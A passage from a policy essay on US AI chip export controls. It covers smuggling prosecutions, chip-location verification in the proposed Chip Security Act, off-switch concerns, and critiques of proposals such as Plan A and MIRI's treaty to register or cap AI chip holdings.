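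The June text would also make it easier to tighten the controls than to loosen them. BIS could not approve a Blackwell sale or raise the bill's thresholds during the fixed period, but it would keep its separate power under the Export Control Reform Act to restrict weaker chips or more countries at any time. For someone worried about escalation, this is a better reason to oppose the bill than the Blackwell ban, which would change little for Chinese buyers who already cannot get a licence.

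Some evidence suggests that years of controls have changed what people regard as normal, as Volokh's is-ought heuristic would predict. American Action Forum doubts that export controls can do more than slow China down, and it warns of their cost to American companies. Yet it concludes that the main question is "no longer whether to control access to computing power, but how". It also cites the growing military importance of AI, which could have led it to the same view even without the earlier controls.

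A critic of government power over chips might still favour the AI Overwatch Act because it would stop a president from offering Blackwell chips to Beijing in a trade deal. Officials have used their licensing powers to seek investment from Saudi Arabia and a share of Nvidia's revenue from China. Under the Act, a president could still bargain with the licences that other countries need.

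## Tracking chips after sale

A ban on selling the GB300 to China would bind Nvidia and its customers, but a chip can change hands several times after the first sale. Nvidia sells to server builders such as Dell and Supermicro, which may sell to distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for a reseller's actions unless they knew the reseller planned to divert the chips. The companies must ask questions when they see warning signs, but nobody has to check where the chips are a year later.

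Bans also make smuggling more profitable, because smugglers can charge more when legal supply is scarce. People who support a sales ban therefore soon want a way to find out where the chips went. The Chip Security Act, part of the same defence bill as the AI Overwatch Act, would provide one.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, which is broadly consistent with SemiAnalysis' figure of 1.5 gigawatts' worth of chips. A data centre needs about 1.4 kilowatts to run and cool each H100, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly a million of them, which is within Epoch's range.

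Prosecutors have documented far less than Epoch's estimate. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites a March 2026 case in which the Justice Department accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. At about $283,000 each, the price is closer to that of a server with eight GPUs than of a single chip. If the 600 items were servers, the plot involved about 4,800 GPUs, less than 1% of Epoch's estimate.

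Another 2026 indictment accuses three men affiliated with Supermicro, including an executive, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly showed inspectors nonworking replicas of servers that had already gone to China, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. If the charges are true, an official site visit did not reveal that the real servers were missing.

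Singapore prosecutors have also charged three men with fraud over Nvidia servers, after American investigators began asking whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third parties there. The Straits Times reported in July 2026 that the cases were still pending.

### The Megaspeed case

The largest case concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese technology giants. It bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which drew on a New York Times investigation. Megaspeed allegedly either made the chips available to Chinese companies or shipped them on to China. Renting out the chips was generally legal at the time, but shipping them to China required a licence.

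Tom's Hardware later reported that US officials became suspicious because Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centres seemed able to hold. Singapore's government opened its own investigation. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

On 8 December 2026, the day negotiators published the defence bill, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. It accuses him of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* calls Shao a Megaspeed executive, but CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* describes him as the head of a separate company that works with it. A photograph in the indictment, which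 appears in The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), shows Shao with Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of the Supermicro defendants, at an American manufacturer's office in January 2025. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, The Business Times reports, and no court has ruled on the charges.

At $30,000 each, $2 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. Even if all of them had gone to China, which nobody has shown, they would be only about a tenth of Epoch's estimate. Either most smuggling has escaped prosecution or the estimate is too high. A reliable record of where chips are would help show which is true, and it would have let officials find out early whether Megaspeed's chips were still in Southeast Asia.

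### Where a chip is, who uses it and for what

Avellar and Grunewald sort the available checks by whether they establish a chip's location, its user or its use. They consider only methods that officials or companies could start using within about a year. The table gives some of their ratings.

| Question | Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Inspectors visit and compare serial numbers | High | Invasive |
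| Where is the chip? | The owner returns a randomly chosen chip at short notice | High | Relatively invasive |
| Where is the chip? | A server times the chip's reply to a signal | High | Not invasive |
| Who is the customer? | The seller investigates who owns the buyer | Medium | Not invasive |
| What is it for? | The seller compares the declared use with the buyer's business | Low | Not invasive |
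| What is it for? | Auditors examine how much capacity a cloud company gives its customers | Medium | Relatively invasive |

None of the checks on users and uses has a high rating. BIS's November 2026 rule on rentals depends on such checks, because a GB300 in Johor will pass any location check even while a developer in Shanghai trains a model on it. To enforce the limit on Chinese tenants, officials need to know who the customers are and how much compute each one gets.

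Returning randomly chosen chips would probably cause little disruption, because data centres already replace a few broken ones. At an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 restricted GPUs, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which is too little time to bring back a chip that had been moved to another country.

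BIS has too few staff and too little modern technology to do much of this tracking itself. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this would not be enough. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors, though no such system exists yet.

### How timed signals limit a chip's location

Timing a signal is cheap because it uses features that advanced AI chips already have. It works as follows:

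1. The chipmaker gives each chip its own secret key and updates the chip's built-in software so that it can answer location requests.
2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends the result back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, to make sure that the right chip replied.

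The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = (reply time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, because no signal can travel faster.

Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a GB300 that its owner has registered at a data centre in Johor, just across the strait, and the reply takes 2 milliseconds:

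(2 ÷ 2) × 300 = 300 kilometres

The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away. A reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in China.

If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit rises to 4,500 kilometres. That range includes much of China, but the chip may still be in Johor, with a busy network delaying the reply. So although a fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, officials can only treat a slow one as a reason to investigate further.

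The method is weaker near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so even a chip that replies to a server there within 2 milliseconds could be in either country. Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of servers near places with a high risk of diversion.

By one estimate, the tracking software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and its servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. These sums are small compared with the price of one large data centre. Engineers have made a basic version work on the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own software, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

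Timed signals cannot locate a chip that is switched off, so smugglers could still divert one from a ship or warehouse. A determined owner might also interfere with the network, and an attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify its results. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use timed signals to choose which sites to inspect. In the Supermicro case, the non-working replica servers could not have signed a reply, but someone would still have had to request one.

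### What the Chip Security Act would require

According to the official record of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with three other Republicans and four Democrats. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. On 28 June, Huizenga offered a revised version for the defence bill, and the U.S. House of Representatives published that version. Negotiators may have changed some details since.

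The June text would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for every data-centre AI chip that leaves the United States or moves within or between foreign countries. The term suggests a device inside the chip, but the definition is much wider. Any of these could count:

- regular audits or stocktakes at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
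- timed signals to a trusted server
- another method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the department would have to tell Congress by about July 2027 which mechanisms it had chosen, propose rules by about September and put them into force by December. A year later it would report on stronger mechanisms and then have up to two years to require them.

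Commerce could also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, or when someone seems to have tampered with it. Companies would first get a reasonable time to repair the fault. Commerce would decide which companies must report. Separately, the department could record the location and current user of every exported chip, and demand the information it needs from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or transports these chips.

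The secretary could waive any of these requirements if they were hurting American companies' ability to compete with foreign chipmakers. A waiver would require 30 days' notice to Congress, a detailed analysis and a finding that the requirements no longer served national security.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, which suggests that the government would not employ many inspectors.

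The bill became less strict as it moved through Congress. An early version, which Avellar and Grunewald quote, called for "mechanisms that implement location verification". The June text calls only for a reliable way to tell whether someone has diverted the chip, which an audit could satisfy. The May 2025 text on congress.wiki defined a mechanism as something physical or built into a chip's software or hardware, while a U.S. House draft that July already mentioned on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the original bill with the committee's March 2026 version. The table adds the June version.

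| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for securing exported chips | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS about unconfirmed chips | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Required | Optional | Optional |

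The duty to secure chips also narrowed. In March, Commerce had to secure them "to the maximum extent practicable", but by June it had to do so only to the extent set out in its own recommendations to Congress.

### From a locator to an off switch

A system for locating smuggled chips could later be used to control chips that nobody has smuggled. To locate chips, the Commerce Department and the chipmakers would need a secret key in each chip, software that answers a distant server, and perhaps a national record of owners. Once those were in place, they could add an off switch with little more than an instruction for the chip to stop working unless the server sends approval. This is almost exactly like Volokh's example of street cameras, which make wider surveillance easier once they are installed.

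Tracking could also create demand for a kill switch. An official who learned that 5,000 GPUs in Malaysia had stopped responding would know something was wrong but have no way to get them back. Analysts already cite the H200's lack of a "kill-switch" as one reason its sale conditions are hard to enforce. This demand would be another example of what Volokh calls an enforcement need.

American owners also have some reason to worry. Nvidia is unlikely to design separate GB300s for Texas and Malaysia, so chips sold in either place would probably have the same features. The June text would not direct Commerce to apply the bill's requirements to chips in the United States, but a later Congress could extend them to those chips without a redesign by Nvidia.

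The bill does not forbid an off switch either. It states that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require one, or to require geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. That wording leaves room for officials to require either one on their own judgement. The department must also consider ways to prevent the "unauthorized use" of chips when it studies stronger mechanisms, and an off switch is one such way.

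Some supporters of tracking already have further uses in mind. Avellar and Grunewald write that the same checks could help monitor future international agreements on AI. Rehman wants Commerce's record of exported chips to be compulsory partly because it could help verify a treaty. Many people would welcome such a treaty, but someone who supports tracking only to catch smugglers should be aware of these other uses.

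Nvidia has publicly opposed off switches since August 2025, when David Reber, its chief security officer, argued that hackers could also exploit a built-in way to disable a chip. This is a strong objection to off switches, but it applies less to timed signals, which add some software for an attacker to target but no command to shut the chip down.

Nvidia has said less about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing,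 and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. In December 2025, however, the company had already announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Customers choose whether to use the tool, while the bill would let the government require a check.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, which Huizenga had proposed in a bill about eleven weeks earlier. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, and the regulator published no evidence. Chinese officials also had a commercial motive, to protect Huawei. Still, the episode suggests that a tracking proposal can reduce Nvidia's sales before it becomes law, and buyers in Riyadh or Jakarta may have similar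 doubts.

### Location in place of wider bans

Defenders of the bill can argue that it would require much less than critics fear. A cloud company could comply with the June text by taking inventory of its chips, and no exported chip would need new hardware to prove its location. The Commerce Department could initially require only techniques that were feasible when the bill became law. A timed signal does not reveal what the chip is calculating. The requirements also exclude gaming cards and ordinary computer processors.

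A reliable off switch would also take far longer to build than a location check. Ansari describes one design in which thousands of small circuits spread across a chip each hold an allowance of computing that runs down with use and needs official renewal. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have such controls. A software-only switch would be quicker to add, but the owners most likely to have their chips shut down would have the strongest reason to remove it.

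Supporters of the bill add that tracking could make wider restrictions unnecessary. The bill's 2025 text said better detection would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) likewise argues that the bill would make existing controls more effective. The five-country licence requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a blunter alternative. It applies even to a Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers, though regular checks could show that its chips had never left Johor.

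The prospect of looser controls is the best argument for tracking on grounds of liberty as well as security, but the June text does not guarantee them. It would require Commerce only to consider recommending looser controls for chips with tracking, not to adopt them. If BIS keeps the five-country requirement after tracking begins, tracking will have added to owners' burden instead of reducing it.

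### The complaint that the bill is too weak

Rehman, who supports tracking and admits to having no legal training, thinks the bill is too lenient on smugglers. The definition mentions "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare. Rehman would require random or short-notice visits, which nuclear inspectors use alongside scheduled ones. The alleged deception in the Supermicro case supports this criticism, although the bill as written would allow Commerce to order surprise visits.

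Rehman also objects to the deadlines. If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce might not require stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030, when the GB300 would be about five years old. Even the first deadline is late for someone who expects AI to become dangerous within a year or two. Commerce could act before the deadlines, but it would have to consult industry at each stage, and industry has lobbied against the bill.

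Critics who fear an off switch and those who want stricter tracking both object partly to how much the bill leaves to Commerce. The secretary could require only annual stocktakes, or could require timed signals everywhere and keep a record of every chip abroad. Congress moved towards the lighter approach. In just over a year, while estimates of smuggling grew and prosecutors brought their largest cases, it doubled the main deadline and made the reports to BIS optional.

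## Proposals to register or limit who may hold AI chips

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department track AI chips abroad, but a company in Texas could still buy as many GB300s as it could afford without registering them. Some people who fear superintelligence propose that anyone who holds more than a few AI chips, in America as well as China, should declare them and let inspectors check how they are used. They argue that a model nobody can control would be just as dangerous if an American company trained it. None of these proposals is law.

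### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing each other and then delay superintelligence until 2040. In the story, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030 if the two governments had done nothing. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stressed in their blog announcement that *AI 2040* describes what should happen, not what they expect.

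The blogger Scott Alexander wrote some of the text, though he is not a listed author. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he lists the plan's rules for chips:

- Factories that make AI chips register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers do the same, and need further permission to resell.
- Data centres that house the chips also register, and must be very secure against cyberattack to pass inspection.
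- Data centres that train models publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and let someone verify that they are running the code they claim to run.
- The chips eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time.

Alexander gives Google as an example of a buyer and mentions no minimum, so someone who bought a single GB300 might have to register too.

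Both governments would also have to find the chips that companies already own. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that most are in data centres too large to hide, and that inspectors could trace others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would locate 98.5% of the chips. Owners would move their chips to licensed sites, which inspectors from the other country could visit.

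Based on Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, the remaining 1.5% would be 300,000 H100s, or between 79,000 and 119,000 GB300s. The target seems ambitious because Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100s is more than 3% of the same total, and smuggled chips are the hardest to trace through sales records. The world will have far more chips by 2029, so 660,000 would be a smaller share, but smugglers may have moved many more by then.

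The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead. That calculation depends on how much a lack of chips slows research. In *Plan A*, a list of questions for further work, Larsen (2026) estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about six times slower. The group's 80% range is 3.5 to 8 times, and Larsen writes that the group's members had different intuitions about secret projects.

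### A switch in the rival's hands

A treaty of this kind includes the power to halt chips because it leaves most of the hardware running. If the deal collapsed, either country could use its data centres for a crash programme. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this unused potential to dry wood. If research would otherwise have sped up gradually, the available compute could make it speed up suddenly, and the failed treaty would have increased the danger.

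Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". In Forethought's example, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips work only while they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China. China could stop a breach by withholding the messages. The United States would have the same power over Chinese chips. Alexander notes that the software may not be ready in time. If it isn't, the countries would start with cruder switches.

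Nvidia's objection to off switches, that hackers could use them too, is stronger here because a foreign government would hold the switch by design. A critic on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that radar can show that a country has launched nuclear missiles, but experts would probably disagree about whether a training run was dangerous. China might also use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example if it thought its own economy relied less on AI chips and would suffer less from a shutdown.

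The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin sees some merit in the design. A switch that shuts down everyone's chips, including those of whoever uses it, is harder to abuse than one that lets a government cut off only its enemies.

### Eight chips, or sixteen

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants a stricter regime. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would stop dangerous advances in AI until development could proceed safely, while preserving access to current applications. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, restrict some research and track chips. Owners could hold up to the equivalent of 16 H100s without monitoring.

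Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggested a lower limit in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would make it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 outside international monitoring. Nvidia's leading chips in wide use that year, the H100 and H200, have the same TPP, so the limit converts to GB300s as follows:

8 × 15,832 = 126,656 TPP

126,656 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 2.1 GB300 GPUs

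The result rises to 3.2 chips with the GB300's lower score of about 40,000, which is for 8-bit or 16-bit calculations. The table applies both scores to each limit and rounds small results down to whole chips.

| Proposal | What the figure limits or estimates | H100s | GB300 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Chips one owner may hold without monitoring | 8 | 2 or 3 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Chips one owner may hold without monitoring | 16 | 4 to 6 |
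| Plan A | Chips inspectors might fail to find, based on sales from 2022 to 2025 | 300,000 | 79,000 to 119,000 |

An eight-GPU server, a standard product for companies and university laboratories, would exceed both limits on unmonitored chips if it held GB300-class GPUs. At the $40,000 per H100 that Alexander cites, exceeding the lower limit with H100s would cost more than $320,000. Few private individuals would come close to the limit, but many research groups and small companies would.

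The two limits are set low to leave a wide margin of safety. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about 20 years to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Better algorithms could reduce the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model, but nobody knows by how much.

A fixed limit would also allow fewer chips each year, as happened with the threshold of 4,800 in the export rules. If 16-bit speeds keep doubling every 1.43 years, a single data-centre chip will reach the draft treaty's limit about four years after the GB300. Anyone who bought one would then need monitoring, even though the limit had stayed the same.

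Monitoring on this scale is not yet practical without heavy disruption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes physical inspections, which could start immediately if governments let inspectors into data centres, and location checks built into chips. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) writes that the tools for this are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Alexander expects the technology for Plan A to take one or two years to prepare.

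### The surveillance objection

According to Alexander, several people called Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon" (a panopticon is a prison designed so that one guard can watch every inmate). He does not name them, but other critics have made similar arguments under their own names.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls the result "a recipe for authoritarianism". He supports outside audits of AI companies and would reconsider stronger measures if he saw evidence that AI was about to improve very quickly and escape control.

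Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that states have usually done more harm than companies and that Plan A would give governments new tools for repression. He points to its "network taps", devices that let inspectors see data moving through a data centre. He thinks the system is built to catch countries that break the deal but does little to stop governments from abusing it.

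The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's critique at length and replies that the US government already has these powers, because a president can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, block a model with export controls or look inside a data centre. It argues that the taps would let the public and other countries see what the US government can already see. Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 supports the point about export controls. But when a government has to demand access, the company can refuse, publicise the demand or go to court, as one of Anthropic's customers did. A permanent tap would remove the company's chance to do so.

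The LessWrong critic makes the most specific version of the surveillance objection. Plan A predicts that most of the economy will depend on AI. If inspectors can read what goes into and comes out of the models, they can read a great deal of what people write, plan and buy. Plan A promises consumers "zero data retention", meaning that companies would not store their conversations, but the critic finds that it limits this promise to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide (between 26,000 and 40,000 GB300s). Another 100 million H100-equivalents could offer a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion would offer none, so only about one in a million would come with the full guarantee.

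The critic also points out that the plan has elaborate measures to stop China or the United States from leaving the deal but nothing comparable to make either government respect privacy, so officials could drop the privacy rules and keep everything else.

One of the plan's authors replied in the discussion that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. He added that Plan A would still work "OK" with much more private use of AI and without its ban on open-weight models. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) summarises a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors. It likewise says that data centres serving customers would stay private.

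These answers make the plan look less threatening, but they don't solve the problem of enforcement. Another participant in the discussion argued that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar plan that gives the power to whoever carries it out. Governments would have good reason to prefer the second. They lose little by abandoning privacy if the plan can succeed without it.

The programmer George Hotz objects to the plan for a reason unrelated to surveillance. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he rejects the premise that superintelligence could take over the world, because real projects are constrained by supply chains, faulty parts and slow boats. Someone who agrees with him has no reason to accept any of the plan's drawbacks. Buterin, who is unsure which side is right, suggests that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above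 25%, that would make everyone more willing to consider a slowdown.

### Alexander's comparison with medicines

Alexander replies that governments already regulate many products this way. His main example is the American system for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories register and accept inspections, pharmacies must show they are secure, and each sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors across the state can consult. The system causes a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and the rules have not turned the country into a police state.

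He expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because there are fewer factories, owned by larger companies. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for burdensome regulation. In a footnote, he says his own estimate is a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, while a chip expert he consulted estimated a move from the 20th to the 95th.

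The comparison with medicines is a good answer to the claim that registering factories and large buyers must lead to tyranny, but it is weaker on evasion. Alexander contrasts medicines with cocaine, whose prohibition led to violent raids and drug cartels, and that difference depends partly on how hard people try to get around the rules. The charges in the Supermicro case suggest that restricted chips already attract determined smugglers. If Plan A limited the supply of chips while demand kept growing, officials might need more intrusive searches than they use for Xanax factories.

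The comparison with pharmacies also leaves out the two features that most worry the critics. A tap on a data centre might show what millions of people asked an AI, while a pharmacy's records show who bought a drug. The critics also fear that a foreign government could shut down American data centres, which no foreign government can do to American pharmacies.

### The checks of January 2026

Alexander lists several chip rules, including identity checks on buyers and their customers, and asks whether readers would find these rules dystopian. He then says that the Trump administration imposed all of them in January 2026, and that none of Plan A's critics seems to have complained.

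These conditions apply to sales of chips such as the H200 to China, but not to an American company buying the same chips for a data centre in Texas. Alexander is right that few people noticed them, but someone can reasonably accept checks on exports to a rival country and object to the same checks on everyone at home.

Alexander's argument is some evidence for the slippery-slope objection. The Commerce Department wrote the conditions for a narrow purpose, and within months Alexander, who supports much wider controls, was citing them to show that such controls are normal. This is close to Volokh's is-ought heuristic. Alexander probably wanted to point out a double standard, and he calls the January policy a "dumb idea", but he also writes that its rules are "a substantial fraction of the way to Plan A's".

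He adds that Americans already live with a good deal of surveillance. Banks report suspicious payments, and OpenAI staff review some conversations that suggest violence. Plan A would reduce monitoring of conversations by requiring zero data retention. This requirement helps his case only if governments keep the promise, and only for the AI use it covers.

### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Many readers wanted to know whether they would need a licence for a laptop, and Alexander says they would not. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device does not contain one. Someone could try to link many ordinary devices, but slow connections and small memories would waste most of their computing power. The largest successful training run across separate sites has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, even with proper AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model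 would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which is more than any government could secretly enlist.

The estimate is a good reason not to regulate laptops today, but it is based on current devices and training methods, and both will change. If the world had twice as many equally powerful devices, the share of devices needed would fall to between 2.5 and 5%. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed to a tenth, the share would fall to between 0.25 and 0.5%.

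The line between AI chips and consumer hardware is also less clear than the price of an H100 suggests. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has about 42% of the H100's TPP, and in 2023 the export rules already covered its predecessor, the RTX 4090. By raw score, 19 RTX 5090s would exceed Yudkowsky and Soares's limit, although gaming cards have less memory and no direct links to each other. Alexander writes that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year. At that rate, the computing power of a $40,000 H100 would cost about $1,130 after ten years:

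40,000 × 0.7^10 ≈ 1,130

To address this risk, Plan A would consider two measures if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. The first is a cap on total production, with tradable permits for manufacturers, which Alexander compares to a tax. The second is a redesign of phone and computer chips so that they can't train AI, after which manufacturers could sell as many as they liked. Nobody would need a licence or lose a device they already owned.

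Alexander writes that if AI does not cause an economic boom, "maybe we can skip the second one", meaning the tax. But he also says that even without a boom, production would reach twice current levels in the mid-2030s, several years before the plan's restrictions are due to end. Demand could rise sooner if people start running AI at home. One Astral Codex Ten reader commented that they would buy AI chips for home use if the price were anywhere near affordable.

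The plan itself includes the step that critics predict, from rules for data centres to rules for consumers. Enforcement would drive that step, because limits on AI chips make ordinary chips more useful to anyone trying to avoid the limits. However, the plan announces the step in advance and says what would trigger it, so people can weigh the whole package before accepting any of it. A redesign might also affect consumers little, as with Nvidia's slightly slower RTX 4090 D for China. A chip that could not train AI at all would be a larger change, since training a model and running one use much the same calculations.

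The greater danger is that the plan takes longer than hoped. Alexander acknowledges in *Introducing Plan A* that chips and algorithms keep improving, and that a deal becomes impossible to enforce once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous model. He writes that stopping that progress entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions", so he wants to finish the work within a few decades. If safety research ran late, governments would have to choose between abandoning the deal and adopting the kind of measures the plan was meant to avoid.

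### The ban on new open-weight models

After 2030, Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, because developers can't keep safeguards on a model once other people have its weights. Officials would not search people's computers for existing open-weight models. Alexander expected open models to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if current trends continued.

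He calls the ban "a genuine cost to freedom" but thinks it may matter less than it seems. Training a recent open model costs more than $100 million. If that rises to $10 billion by 2030, companies may stop giving their models away even if the law allows it. In exchange, the plan would require developers to publish their research methods, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

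Krier objects that published algorithms are a poor substitute, since they matter less as more of the progress comes from compute. A small company could download and run an open-weight model, but it couldn't afford the chips to recreate one from a paper. Alexander defends the plan but worries that a "less-idealistic government" might adopt the ban and leave out the duty to publish. His slippery-slope argument resembles the LessWrong critic's fear about privacy, since in both cases officials could keep their new powers and drop the limits on them.

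Government policy in 2026 was moving the other way. Wright reported in *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump's Safety Theater Makes No Sense* (August 2026) that the White House's new framework for reviewing models before release would exempt open models altogether.

### Whether export controls make such a regime more likely

Export controls would supply much of what Plan A or the MIRI treaty would need, including BIS's definition of an AI chip and the tracking that the Chip Security Act could add. Alexander describes the rule that factories may sell only to licensed customers and writes that "something like this is already in place." A government that wanted to register American owners could extend these systems much more cheaply than it could build new ones, as in Volokh's example of street cameras.

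Some people want the tools partly for this reason. A report from IFP recommends that BIS close gaps in the chip controls and track chip sales, and that Congress keep open the option of international cooperation on AI that automates AI research. The report does not call for registering American owners, but the same sales records could be used for that too. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing the podcast interview with Kokotajlo, include chip tracking in his list of measures for the near future. The list also includes "enforcing or repealing export controls", so he does not treat the controls themselves as essential.

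The two policies have very different aims, however. Senator Banks supports limits on chip sales because he wants the United States to win a race for military superiority. Plan A would end the race in something close to a tie and let Beijing switch off American chips. Most politicians who voted for sales limits to win that race would have strong reasons to reject Plan A. The AI Overwatch Act even loosens controls on trusted American companies that send chips to their own data centres abroad. Chipmakers would probably fight registration at home harder than they have fought tracking overseas, because it would affect most of their customers.

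Another obstacle is that Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law to make American companies register chips they use in the United States. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic showed that officials can stretch the Export Control Reform Act to cover foreigners inside the country, but the Act still does not cover a GB300 that an American company buys and uses in Texas.

Export controls might also make an agreement harder to carry out. They have created a market for smuggled chips, which are the hardest for inspectors to find. They have also encouraged China to build up its own chip industry, so inspectors would have to rely more on Chinese companies' records. These problems weigh against the leverage that some supporters of a deal see in the controls.

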